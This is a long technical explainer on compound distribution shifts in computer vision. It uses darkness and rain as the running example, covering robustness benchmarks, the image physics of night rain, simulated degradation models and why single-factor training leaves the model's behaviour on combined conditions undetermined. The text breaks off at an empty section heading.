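# Compound distribution shifts: why models trained on darkness and rain separately can fail on a rainy night

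## What a compound shift is and how robustness is measured

A compound distribution shift occurs when a machine-learning model in use encounters a combination of adverse conditions that was rare or absent in its training data. For example, a model that processes images from a car's camera may be trained on thousands of images of dark roads and thousands of rainy roads, but hardly any of rainy nights. The model can learn to detect pedestrians in the dark or in the rain, but still miss them when it is both dark and raining.

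Engineers train vision models of this kind on images with labels such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", using a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. This favours good outputs on images like those in the training set but doesn't guarantee them on other images. A distribution describes which images occur and how often. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which collects ten datasets from applications such as tumour detection and wildlife monitoring, defines a distribution shift as a difference between the training and test distributions.

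*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists several types of such differences: covariate shift (the images change), label shift (class frequencies change) and concept shift (the relation between image and label changes). Rain and darkness are mostly covariate shift, since a pedestrian in the rain is still a pedestrian. They probably also bring some label shift, because fewer cyclists are out on a wet night.

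A factor is one respect in which the environment varies, such as time of day or weather. An effect is an adverse value of a factor, such as darkness or rain, together with what it does to the sensor data. Two factors with two values each give four conditions:

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| **Day** | no effect; in training | rain alone; in training |
| **Night** | darkness alone; in training | darkness and rain; absent from training |

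Training on the three filled conditions is single-factor training because every effect appears in the data, but no image contains more than one. Rainy nights are a held-out combination when researchers deliberately exclude them from training and use them only for testing.

Koh and colleagues describe data as a mixture of domains, each with its own fixed distribution and a weight for its share of the mixture. The four conditions in the table can be treated as domains. For example, the training mixture could be 40% dry days, 30% rainy days, 30% dry nights and 0% rainy nights, while the mixture in use in a wet city might be 45% dry days, 20% rainy days, 25% dry nights and 10% rainy nights. Only the weights differ between the two mixtures, and the change that matters is the increase in rainy nights from 0% to 10%.

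### Unseen effects, unseen combinations, rare combinations

Training data can fall short of a rainy night in three ways, and the remedies differ.

The training data may lack one of the effects altogether. If all the training images come from dry weather, the model has no examples of what rain does to a picture, by day or by night. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), which describes images by attributes much like the factors here, calls this "unseen data shift". *Change is Hard* (2023) calls it "attribute generalization" and describes it as harder than the other basic shifts and more common in real data.

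Or the training data may contain both effects but never in the same image, which is the main case considered here. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) describes this case using brightness and contrast, where the training set may contain images with a shift in either one but none with shifts in both. This differs from an unseen effect because the model has trained on each effect separately. A person who had driven on dark roads and on wet ones would expect to manage a first dark, wet road, perhaps with more care. It seems reasonable to hope for the same from a model, but whether it can do this has to be tested.

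Finally, the combination may be present but rare, say five rainy nights in 50,000 images. Koh and colleagues point out that when a test domain is very rare in training, the problem does not fit cleanly into either of their two categories, new domains or changed proportions. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* treats an unseen value as the limiting case of an under-represented one. The same reasoning applies to pairs of effects. There is no fixed number of images at which a combination stops being effectively new to a model, because that number would depend on the model, the task and how varied the images are. The definition of a compound shift therefore includes combinations that training "barely contained".

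The existing terms for distribution shift do not quite fit an unseen combination. If weather and time of day are treated as two attributes, every value of each appears in training, but rain and darkness never occur together there, although they do when the model is used. If the two are merged into a single "condition" attribute with four values, the rainy night is an unseen value. Both descriptions are correct, but the second hides the fact that rain and darkness each appear in training.

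*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the similar-sounding term "concurrent" to mean that different kinds of shift affect different attributes of a dataset. In its example of face images, age is correlated with gender in training but not in testing, and the style of the images also changes. The paper explicitly excludes cases where one kind of shift affects several attributes. Its results are relevant to messy shifts in general but do not directly measure what happens when two familiar effects first occur together.

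### Scores and severity

Accuracy is the share of test images to which a classifier gives the correct label. It suits tasks with one answer per image.

A driving system has to find many objects in one image and draw a box around each. The usual score for such detectors is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. Lowering the confidence threshold lets the detector find more of the true objects but also produces more false alarms. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number per class, and mAP is the mean over classes, on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

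Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is used in image restoration, which tries to recover a clean image from a degraded one. It compares the restored image with the clean one pixel by pixel: PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE), where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. PSNR is measured in decibels, and a gain of 3 decibels means roughly half the squared error. Because the error is averaged over all pixels, a restored image can score well even if it has lost the few pixels that showed a pedestrian.

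Severity is how strongly an effect is present. *RobustCLEVR* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2023), a benchmark built from computer-rendered scenes, defines it formally so that severity zero leaves the image unchanged and a higher severity always makes it less similar to the original under some chosen measure. Most benchmarks instead use a few fixed levels. Drenkow and Unberath object that real-world severity is continuous, that designers set the levels by rule of thumb without controlling for the loss of image quality, and that tests treat all levels as equally likely. These problems matter more for combinations such as a rainy night, which need a severity for each effect. If level 3 of rain degrades an image far more than level 3 of darkness, a test that combines them mostly measures robustness to rain.

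### One corruption at a time

It is nearly impossible to photograph the same street dry, wet, dark, and both dark and wet with every car in the same place. Researchers therefore often use an algorithm to add darkness, rain or both to a clean image, and the result is called a corruption. The labels stay valid, and each corrupted image has an exact clean counterpart.

ImageNet-C set the pattern for robustness benchmarks. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, using the validation images of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), each at five severities, which makes 75 test conditions. For each type, Hendrycks and Dietterich sum a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an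 older network used as the baseline. The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, with AlexNet at 100. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scored 76.7, but its advantage over AlexNet depended heavily on the corruption, with scores of 57 for brightness changes and 89 for frosted-glass blur. A second version of the score first subtracts each model's error on clean images. By this measure, robustness seemed if anything to have declined from AlexNet to ResNet-50, because most of the apparent gain came from ResNet-50 being better at clean images.

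Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the probability of a correct answer, averaged over a set of corruptions weighted by how often each occurs in the world. This definition allows combinations, because darkening an image and then adding rain is also a function from images to images and could belong to the set. Their introduction mentions that people cope with snow, blur, pixelation and "novel combinations of these". Their benchmark applies the corruptions separately, except that the images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a noisy image also has slight compression damage.

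ImageNet-C also differs from the rainy-night problem in that its rules discourage training on the corruptions, so it measures performance on unseen effects. A model could do well on ImageNet-C and still fail on combinations of effects it had trained on separately, or the reverse.

Researchers still test one corruption at a time. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) present BENCH-C, a test for models that answer written questions about images. It applies 19 corruptions at five severities to the images for 849 multiple-choice questions, producing 80,655 corrupted versions, and leaves the questions and answer options unchanged. They use single corruptions because the source of any change is then easier to interpret. They acknowledge that mixed degradations may be closer to some real deployments, but write that these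 "can entangle multiple visual factors".

Testing corruptions one at a time is useful for diagnosis. If a model fails under motion blur alone, an engineer knows where to look, whereas a failure under blur, noise and darkness together could have several causes. Combinations are also harder to test in practice, because their number grows quickly and the order of operations matters. Blurring a noisy image gives a different picture from adding noise to a blurred one.

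A model's scores on single corruptions are not enough to predict its score on a combination. Two models with identical averages over 15 corruptions could differ widely on pairs. Drenkow and Unberath question whether the single corruptions are realistic, because in a camera one effect often causes another. Low light, for example, leads to longer exposure, which leads to motion blur. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) object in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* that most earlier methods were judged only on single corruptions, although rain, fog and bright sun can occur together.

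The survey by Wang and colleagues includes one exception, Continuously Changing Corruptions, a dataset in which each image has a pair of corruptions. Real footage does not solve the problem by itself, because someone still has to sort it by condition. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models answer questions about video, using simulated corruptions and 572 real driving clips. It sorts the clips into rain (190), snow (109), night (153), fog (100) and others (20), and reports a score for each of the four named conditions but none for rain at night. Real footage is still useful because models can rank differently on it than in simulation. MiniCPM-V 4.5, a small open model, did better than Cosmos-Reason2-8B in simulated rain but worse in real rain (67.9% against 74.2%). The scenes and questions differ between the two sets, so the simulation may not be the only cause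 of the reversal.

### A harder image or a failure to generalize

If a model scores poorly on a test that includes rainy nights, it may never have learned to handle darkness and rain together, or the images may contain less information for any model to use. More training data would help with the first problem, but better headlights might help more with the second.

A jointly trained reference separates the two. This is a model of the same kind, trained on data that include the combination, and tested on the same images. In an invented example, both models reach 92% on clean images:

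| Model and test images | Accuracy | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Either model, dry day | 92% | |
| Jointly trained reference, rainy night | 75% | 17 points: harder image |
| Single-factor training, rainy night | 55% | 20 points: failure to generalize |

The total drop is 37 points, and without the middle row a reader could easily attribute all of it to the combination missing from training. If the reference had scored 57%, better generalization could recover almost none of the drop, even though the single-factor model's score would be the same.

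Koh and colleagues make the same argument for distribution shifts in general. They isolate the effect of a shift by keeping the test data fixed and varying the training data. One of their tasks is to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder for any model to pick out, so a difference between scores in Europe and North America could reflect crop density as well as failure to generalize. Accuracy in the test regions was 63.3% when they trained on a mixture that included those regions, and 49.6% with the ordinary training set. This 13.7-point gap corresponds to the 20 points in the invented example. They generally swapped test-region images in for ordinary ones to keep the training set about the same size, since part of the gain could otherwise have come from having more data.

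Mason and colleagues instead plot their results against a "ceiling" from a model trained and tested on clean images. The distance to that ceiling corresponds to the full 37 points. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a loss in performance among three causes: an increase in hard examples that were already frequent in training, a changed relation between features and outcomes, and poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training. If a combination was wholly absent from training, most of the loss would presumably fall under the third cause, but measuring how much of it was avoidable would still require a reference model.

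The reference model's score is only an estimate of what is achievable. Koh and colleagues note that a model trained to fit the old and new conditions together may do worse on the new ones than a specialist would, and that they tuned their settings for the shifted case, which slightly lowered the reference scores. Having too few rainy nights in the reference model's training data would also lower its score. These errors make the images look harder than they are and the failure to generalize look smaller. In the invented example, if a better reference model reached 80%, the drop attributed to image difficulty would fall from 17 points to 12, and the drop attributed to failure to generalize would rise from 20 to 25, even though the model under test had not changed.

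## How darkness and rain combine in an image

A jointly trained reference helps estimate how much harder rainy-night images are, but it does not explain why. The reasons lie in what happens to light between the street and the finished image. Some of the damage is what a dry night and a rainy day each cause on their own. The rest occurs only when it is both dark and raining, as when raindrops shine in headlights, and a model trained on darkness and rain separately has seen few or no examples of it.

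### From the street to the sensor

A camera sensor converts incoming light into electrons and the electrons into numbers. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) models this as D = KI + N. D is the raw pixel value, I is the number of electrons that the light frees, K is the gain (the total amplification) and N is the sum of all noise.

Darkness reduces I. Photons arrive at random, so even a perfect sensor would count a slightly different number in each exposure, typically varying by the square root of the count. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons by day varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 at night varies by about 10, or 10%. The camera's electronics also add noise, which hardly affects the daytime pixel but is large enough to matter at night.

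The camera can compensate with more gain or a longer exposure. A hundred times more gain makes the night pixel as bright as the day pixel, but it amplifies the random variation too, so the noise stays at 10% of the signal. A longer exposure lowers that percentage by collecting more photons, but it blurs anything that moves. A car at 50 km/h travels about 6 centimetres during a 4-millisecond exposure and 46 centimetres during a 33-millisecond one.

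All of this also happens on dry nights. Rain adds drops between the camera and the scene. *Photometric Model of a Rain Drop*, by Garg and Nayar, treats a drop as a sphere of water, which is accurate for drops less than 1 millimetre in radius, the size of most raindrops. The paper shows that such a drop acts as a wide-angle lens, bending light from almost an entire hemisphere towards the camera. Whatever lies directly behind the drop fills only a small part of that hemisphere, so the drop's brightness depends little on the background. By day the hemisphere usually includes a lot of bright sky, so the drop looks pale even in front of a dark wall. To check the optics, Garg and Nayar photographed an acrylic ball in front of a light box. Their predicted image differed from the photograph by a root-mean-square error of 3 grey levels out of 256.

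At night the same hemisphere is mostly black except for a few lamps, so a drop's brightness depends on where those lamps are. Garg and Nayar also find that light reflected by the drop, which normally matters only near its edge, can become significant when the surroundings contain bright sources such as the sun. A nearby headlamp should have a similar effect.

In photographs, rain usually appears as streaks because the drops move during the exposure. A drop falling at 6 metres per second covers 18 centimetres in 30 milliseconds. Zhang, You and colleagues (2022), in *GTAV-NightRain*, set out how bright a streak is, drawing on Garg and Nayar's work. Suppose the exposure lasts for a time T, and the drop covers a given pixel for a much shorter time τ. During τ the pixel receives light from the drop (E_r) instead of light from the background (E_b), so its value changes by τ(E_r − E_b). Without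 the drop it would have collected T·E_b. The relative change is therefore:

(τ / T) · (E_r / E_b − 1)

Zhang and colleagues give 0.039 as the upper limit for τ/T. If τ/T is 0.02, a value invented for illustration, a drop three times as bright as the road behind it raises the pixel's brightness by 4% on a rainy day. At night, in the same rain, a drop in the headlights might be 50 times as bright as the unlit road beyond, which would raise the pixel's brightness by 98%. A drop far from any lamp might be about as dark as its background and change nothing.

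Darkness can strengthen rain streaks by dimming the background, but it can also weaken them by lengthening the exposure. If the camera quadruples the exposure because it is dark, τ/T falls from 0.02 to 0.005 and the headlit drop brightens its pixel by only about 25%, although more drops cross the pixel in that time. Garg and Nayar show in *When Does a Camera See Rain?* that a suitable choice of exposure time and depth of field can reduce the visibility of rain or even remove it. On a night drive, however, a longer exposure also blurs pedestrians.

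### Effects that need both darkness and rain

Headlights illuminate the drops in front of the car as well as the road. *Fast Reactive Control for Illumination through Rain and Snow* calls this a paradox, because drivers depend on headlights in the dark, but in rain or snow the headlights can reduce visibility. The drops and flakes reflect light back towards the driver and scatter it into the eyes of oncoming drivers. On a rainy day, the same headlights make little difference because daylight is much stronger.

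The light that a small lamp casts on a surface decreases with the square of the distance, so a raindrop 2 metres from the headlamp receives 225 times as much light per unit area as a pedestrian at 30 metres. The exact ratio will vary because real headlamps concentrate their beams, but the nearest drops are still strongly lit and lie in front of the objects the camera has to detect.

The system in *Fast Reactive Control* addresses the problem at its source by lighting only the space around the drops. Carnegie Mellon University's *Smart Headlights* explains that a camera tracks the drops, an algorithm predicts where they will be a few milliseconds later, and the headlight switches off the beams that would hit them. This is possible because rain is mostly empty space. A high-speed camera records separate, widely spaced drops. The long streaks that seem to fill the air appear only when the eye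 or an ordinary camera collects light for longer.

Lamps also determine where in the image rain is visible. In *Rethinking Nighttime Image Deraining via Learnable Color Space Transformation*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that daylight is close to parallel and uniform, whereas artificial light spreads from a few points. Night rain is therefore visible near street lamps, traffic lights and headlights, but hardly visible in dark areas or at the centre of a lamp. Zhang and colleagues note that streaks can also take on the colour of nearby lamps. In *NDLPNet*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) give this unevenness as one reason why methods for removing rain from daytime images perform poorly at night.

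Rain leaves a film of water on the road. Dry asphalt is rough and scatters the headlights' beams in all directions, including back to the car. The water film is smoother and acts partly as a mirror, so it reflects much of that light forwards, away from the camera. This makes the road in front of the car look darker, while oncoming headlights and traffic lights also appear as long, bright reflections. By day the film mostly reflects the sky, which can wash out lane markings but seldom produces isolated bright shapes that resemble vehicle lights.

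Drops on the lens or windscreen also affect the image differently at night. In daylight, each drop distorts a small patch of the scene. When a street lamp or headlight shines through a drop at night, the drop refracts and scatters the light. Guan and colleagues add defocus blur to their simulated images to reproduce this effect.

| | Dry night | Rainy day | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | high | low | high |
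| Motion blur | common | slight | common |
| Falling drops | none | pale streaks across the image | bright near lamps, faint elsewhere |
| Headlight reflected by drops | none | negligible | strong |
| Road surface | diffuse light from headlights | reflections of the sky | dark, with long reflections of lamps |
| Drops on the lens | none | distorted patches | patches with scattered lamp light |

Darkness alone is enough to produce noise and blur. Three other effects become noticeable only when it is both dark and raining: raindrops reflect headlight, the wet road reflects lamps, and drops on the lens scatter lamp light. Even a dataset of every dry-night and rainy-day image in the world would contain almost no examples of these three effects.

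Simulated data often leaves out some of these effects too. Zhang and colleagues rendered night rain in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where nearby lamps affect how the drops look, and produced 12,860 rainy images from 1,286 clean ones. So that each pair differed only in its rain streaks, they switched off puddles, ripples and splashes and kept the wetness of the surroundings constant. Guan and colleagues added simulated rain to rain-free night photographs taken from cars, most of which presumably showed dry roads. Both datasets are suited to removing streaks or drops, but a detector trained on them would learn little about reflections on wet roads.

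### OneRestore's image model

Researchers who want many combinations of effects usually generate them with a few equations. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *OneRestore*, proposed a widely used set of this kind to produce training data for a restoration network. Their model starts with a clean image J and applies three steps in a fixed order:

1. Darkness: multiply J by L^(γ−1), then add random noise. L is an estimate of how well lit each part of the scene is, from 0 to 1, and γ is between 2 and 3.
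2. Rain or snow: for rain, add a layer of streaks R to the darkened image. For snow, replace part of each pixel, so that the new value is (1 − S) times the image plus S times the flake's own brightness, where S is the opacity of the snow.
3. Haze: multiply the result by t and add (1 − t)·A. A is the brightness of the haze, between 0.6 and 0.9. The transmission t is the share of light that gets through, and it falls exponentially with distance.

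The darkening step dims areas with low L the most. With γ = 2, a part of the scene with L = 0.8 keeps 80% of its brightness, while a part with L = 0.2 keeps only 20%. Guo and colleagues leave out the combination of rain and snow because the two seldom occur together. They applied the model to 1,383 clean photographs and made eleven degraded versions of each: four with one effect, five with two and two with three. The resulting dataset, CDD-11, has 13,013 image pairs for training and 2,200 for testing.

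The order in which darkness and rain are applied reflects an assumption about how the rain is lit. For example, suppose a road has brightness 0.40, darkness multiplies brightness by 0.2, and a rain streak adds 0.30. If darkness comes first, as in OneRestore, the road falls to 0.08 and the streak raises it to 0.38, almost five times the brightness of the surrounding road. If rain comes first, the streak raises the road to 0.70, and darkness then reduces the streak to 0.14 and the surrounding road to 0.08, a ratio of 1.75. Applying darkness first leaves the rain as bright as by day, which roughly fits drops in a headlight beam. Applying rain first dims the rain along with the scene, which fits drops far from any lamp.

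A real night photograph contains both kinds of drop, so neither order is right for the whole image. Guan and colleagues therefore multiply their rain layer by the local brightness of the night photograph, and halve that factor in very dark and very bright areas. This puts the streaks around the lamps. The method is an approximation, because a pixel's brightness depends on the object as well as the light. For example, a black coat under a street lamp counts as a dark area in their calculation, although the rain in front of it would be well lit.

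The haze step has a similar problem, because OneRestore uses a single haze brightness A for the whole image and does not lower it when the scene is dark. A dark image with this haze added looks more like a dim scene behind daylit mist than a foggy street at night. *Nighttime Haze Removal with Illumination Correction* (2016) replaces the constant A with a value that varies from point to point, because at night lamps of different colours light the haze in different places.

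OneRestore also adds noise at the wrong stage. In a camera, much of the noise arises at the sensor, after the light has passed through the rain and haze. OneRestore adds it during the darkening step, so the haze step then weakens the noise along with the scene. The paper gives the variance of this noise as 0.03 to 0.08. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that would be a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.28, which is so strong that the figures may actually be standard deviations.

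### A worked example

An invented example shows how darkness and rain, each manageable alone, can together hide a pedestrian. The road has brightness 0.40 and the pedestrian 0.60, so the contrast is 0.20. Darkness multiplies every brightness by 0.2. Rain, treated here as a uniform veil of many distant drops, changes each brightness b to 0.7b + 0.3 × 0.8. This has the same form as OneRestore's haze step, with t = 0.7 and A = 0.8. When both effects are present, darkness is applied before rain. In every condition, the sensor then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.

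| Condition | Road | Pedestrian | Contrast | Contrast divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Darkness | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Rain | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 7 |
| Both | 0.296 | 0.324 | 0.028 | 1.4 |

A detector that needs a ratio of at least 1.8 finds the pedestrian in darkness alone and in rain alone, but misses the pedestrian when it is dark and raining. Darkness brings the ratio close to the limit, so the further 30% loss from rain pushes it below 1.8. Without darkness, the ratio in rain is 7, so rain alone looks almost harmless.

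Training a detector on thousands of rainy nights would not change the ratio of 1.4, so in the earlier terms this is a harder image, not a failure to generalize. A real detector combines many pixels, which averages out some of the noise and lets it work at lower ratios. This helps least with distant pedestrians, who cover only a few pixels.

In the combined image, the true brightness is 0.296 for the road and 0.324 for the pedestrian. Adding up the separate changes gives different values. Darkness lowers the road's brightness by 0.32 and rain raises it by 0.12, which predicts 0.40 − 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.20. The same calculation for the pedestrian predicts 0.60 − 0.48 + 0.06 = 0.18. Both predictions are too dark, and they make the pedestrian darker than the road when the pedestrian is slightly brighter.

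Multiplication works better for the contrast. Darkness leaves 20% of it and the veil leaves 70%, and 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.20 gives exactly 0.028. The example therefore contains a large interaction if the changes should add, but none in the contrast if the remaining fractions should multiply. A model's accuracy may not follow either rule, because a detector can fail suddenly even when contrast falls smoothly.

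The assumption that the rain stays bright in the dark affects the brightness of the road and the pedestrian, but not the contrast between them. If darkness dims the veil as well, its brightness falls from 0.8 to 0.16. The road then has brightness 0.104 and the pedestrian 0.132, much darker than before, but the contrast is still 0.028 because the veil adds the same amount of light to both. With noise of 0.02, the ratio of contrast to noise is again 1.4.

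Streaks brighten some pixels but not their neighbours, so they do not cancel out in this way. A streak that adds 0.30 is 1.5 times as strong as the pedestrian's contrast by day. If the streak stays equally bright in the dark, it is 7.5 times as strong as the remaining contrast of 0.04. If darkness dims it by the same factor as the scene, the ratio stays at 1.5. Streaks that keep their daytime brightness therefore make faint outlines much harder to detect.

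Adding the noise before the veil, as in OneRestore, can reverse the outcome. The veil then multiplies both the contrast and the noise by 0.7, leaving 0.028 and 0.014. Their ratio is 2, the same as in darkness alone, so the detector passes. A simulation that adds noise too early can therefore make combinations look easier than they would be for a real camera. The fixed noise in the example probably has the same effect, because it leaves out the random variation that light from the veil adds.

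### Measurements on simulated images

In *Beyond Additive Composition*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how far combined effects depart from simple addition. They added the changes caused by each effect alone, as in the example above, and compared this predicted result with an image that contained both effects. The errors formed patterns that looked like snow when haze was combined with snow, and like rain streaks when it was combined with rain.

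The OneRestore equations, which Tang and colleagues say their images follow, explain these patterns. Rain alone adds a streak layer R. Haze added afterwards also covers the streaks and reduces them to t·R. The additive prediction still contains the full R, so it is wrong by (1 − t)·R, an error shaped like the streaks. With t = 0.7, the prediction makes each streak too bright by 30% of its original strength. The snow equation gives an error shaped like the flakes for the same reason.

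Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison in a latent space, a compressed numerical description of an image, using the encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion v2.1. The prediction error was 33.0% of the combined shift for haze and snow and 35.7% for haze and rain. These percentages describe the matched examples shown in the paper and are not averages for either weather combination. They are also hard to interpret on their own because the encoder is not linear, so it could produce some error even if the changes in the pixels added up perfectly.

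In a larger test, Tang and colleagues took 200 clean images from CDD-11 and added darkness and snow at strengths they could set separately. They raised the strength of one effect from 0.3 to 0.5 and measured how much the pixels changed, then repeated this with the other effect held at different strengths between 0 and 0.8. The same increase in snow changed the pixels more when the image was darker, but the same increase in darkness changed them less when there was more snow. If the effects simply added, the size of the change would not have depended on the strength of the other effect.

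This asymmetry also follows from the way snow covers a scene. If a flake with brightness 0.9 is in front of a wall with brightness 0.5, raising the flake's opacity from 0.3 to 0.5 changes the pixel by 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.08. If darkness lowers the wall's brightness to 0.1 and the flake stays white, the same increase in opacity changes the pixel by 0.16, because the contrast between flake and wall is greater. Snow, however, reduces the effect of darkness. A flake with an opacity of 0.5 hides half of the wall's brightness, so only half of any further darkening shows through. The result depends on the flakes staying bright while the scene darkens, which again fits snow in headlights better than snow in an unlit field.

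Tang and colleagues also compared images in which their simulation applied both low light and haze with images made by adding together the changes each effect causes separately. They scored each image using their own restoration model's measure of how strongly one effect influences the response to another. The combined image scored higher in 93 of 102 pairs, and the median score was 0.498 for the combined images and 0.159 for the additive ones. The additive images contain no interaction in their pixels, so 0.159 is probably about what the measure gives without one. The test began with 200 candidates, but Tang and colleagues kept only those whose additive version had valid pixel values throughout, which excluded nearly half.

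All of these images are synthetic, and the controlled test uses snow, not rain. The measurements show that standard equations for bad weather do not combine by addition, which is largely predictable from the equations themselves. They do not show how far photographs of real weather depart from addition, and none of these comparisons tests addition for darkness and rain.

For low light and rain, the OneRestore model would give a different result. It darkens the scene and then adds the same streak layer that it would add by day. As long as no pixel exceeds the maximum brightness and the noise is the same in both images, the combined change is exactly the change from darkness plus the change from rain, so the pair would pass a test of additivity. On a real street the pair would probably fail, because the streaks look different at night. Visible streaks gather around the lamps, whereas adding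 the changes from a dry night and a rainy day would put pale streaks across the whole image.

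## What training on each effect alone leaves undetermined

Training adjusts a model to lower its average error on the training images. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) writes this average as a sum of the errors for each condition, weighted by that condition's share of the training data. Single-factor training includes no rainy nights, so errors on them have zero weight. Two models with the same outputs on dry days, dry nights and rainy days therefore have the same training error, even if one is correct on every rainy-night image and the other on none.

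### Three conditions and four weights

A model with only two inputs shows what is missing. Let d be 1 in darkness and 0 in daylight, and let r be 1 in rain and 0 in dry weather. Any function of these two inputs can take the form:

f(d, r) = w0 + w1·d + w2·r + w3·d·r

Suppose f should output the contrast between the pedestrian and the road in the worked example above. That contrast was 0.20 in the clean image, 0.04 in darkness, 0.14 in rain and 0.028 with both. Single-factor training supplies the first three values:

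- Clean (d = 0, r = 0): w0 = 0.20.
- Darkness (d = 1, r = 0): w0 + w1 = 0.04, so w1 = −0.16.
- Rain (d = 0, r = 1): w0 + w2 = 0.14, so w2 = −0.06.

The weight w3 appears in none of these equations, because d·r is zero in all three conditions. On a rainy night the model outputs −0.02 + w3. The correct value of w3 is 0.048, but 0 or 5 would fit the training data just as well. Adding more images from the same three conditions would not change that.

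Something other than the data therefore has to set w3. One common rule, the minimum-norm fit, takes the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the training data. The data fix the first three weights, so this rule sets w3 to zero, which is right only if the effects add. Here they don't, and the model predicts a contrast of −0.02, which would mean the pedestrian is darker than the road.

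*Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) studies predictors that multiply instead. They represent each of the two inputs as a list of numbers, multiply the matching entries and sum the products. With one number per list, the prediction for the rainy night is 0.04 × 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.028. This is exactly right because, in this example, darkness and the veil of rain each leave a fixed fraction of the contrast. Both rules fit the three training conditions perfectly, so the training data give no reason to prefer either.

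The minimum-norm prediction also depends on how the inputs are coded. If d and r are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the same rule predicts 0 for the rainy night, whatever the three contrasts are. In this coding, the lists (1, d, r, d·r) for the four conditions are at right angles to one another, so fitting one condition doesn't affect the prediction for another.

### From four weights to a neural network

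A detector receives pixels, not d and r, and most of its millions of weights affect its output in every condition, so no single weight corresponds to w3. The argument still applies, because many settings of the weights fit the training images equally well but give different outputs on rainy nights. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) shows formally that two processes that turn factors into images can agree on every combination in the training data and disagree on the rest. No method can then tell from that data which process is the real one. The architecture, the optimization and any data augmentation determine how the network behaves on a rainy night.

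Architecture can rule out some behaviours. A network that adds separate corrections for darkness and rain cannot represent an interaction between the two. Most vision networks have no such restriction.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the training error. In the small model, w3 has no influence on that error, so it keeps its starting value, whether that was 0 or a random value such as 0.7. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would pull w3 towards zero.

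*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) analyzes kernel models, which keep their internal features fixed and train only a final weighted sum. Very wide neural networks can behave almost like this. The paper proves that if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, the model's output for an unseen pair is a value for the first component plus a value for the second, however complicated its outputs on the training pairs.

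The sum can still come out wrong. The features usually encode particular pairs as well as single components, and a minimum-norm fit puts some of the weight on the pairs. Those pair terms help on the training data but contribute nothing to a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a "memorization leak". In one of their tasks the model has to add two numbers between −4 and 4, but trains only on pairs that contain a zero. This is the layout of single-factor training, with zero as the clean value. On unseen pairs the model outputs the true sum multiplied by

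m = p·S / (1 + (p − 2)·S)

Here p, the number of values that appear in training with every partner, is 1, and S measures how strongly the features encode single components, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. With S = 0.4, m is 0.67, so the model outputs about 4.7 for 3 + 4. With S = 0, the model becomes a look-up table and outputs 0, like the small model with inputs coded as −1 and 1.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same shrinkage in ordinary trained networks that added up the values of two images placed side by side. In convolutional networks, the shrinkage was stronger when the images were closer together. Darkness and rain change the same pixels, so if this result carries over to weather, the shrinkage is probably relatively strong for that pair.

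Other kinds of training could favour other solutions. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) analyses fits that replace product terms with simpler ones wherever the training data allow. In the small model, under either coding, such a fit drops the product term w3·d·r and adds the two effects.

Augmentation supplies artificial images of the missing condition, for example by adding rain to night photographs. These images constrain the model only on inputs that combine the two effects the way the augmentation algorithm does. If the algorithm adds daytime rain streaks to dark photographs, the detector trains on a kind of rainy scene that seldom occurs at night.

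### Seven conditions out of 64

If K effects can each be present or absent, there are 2^K conditions. Training on the clean condition and each effect alone covers K + 1 of them, so the number of missing conditions grows quickly with K.

| Effects (K) | All conditions | In single-factor training | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 7 | 57 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 1,013 |

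With six effects, the 57 missing conditions are 15 pairs, 20 triples, 15 sets of four, 6 sets of five and one set of all six. A version of f for six effects would have 64 weights, and single-factor training would determine 7 of them. If each effect had five severities, as in ImageNet-C, there would be 46,656 conditions, and single-factor training would cover 31.

These counts don't measure how often a model in use would receive images with a condition missing from its training data. If each of six effects occurred in 10% of images, independently of the others, the 7 covered conditions would account for 89% of images. If each effect occurred in 30%, that share would fall to 42%. Real effects are not independent, however, so some combinations occur much more often than this calculation suggests.

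Training on pairs of effects would cover another 15 conditions and perhaps help with larger combinations. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models, the output for an unseen combination of three effects can include a term for each pair that occurred in training. Such a model could reuse what it learned about darkness and rain together when fog is also present.

### Proofs for unseen combinations

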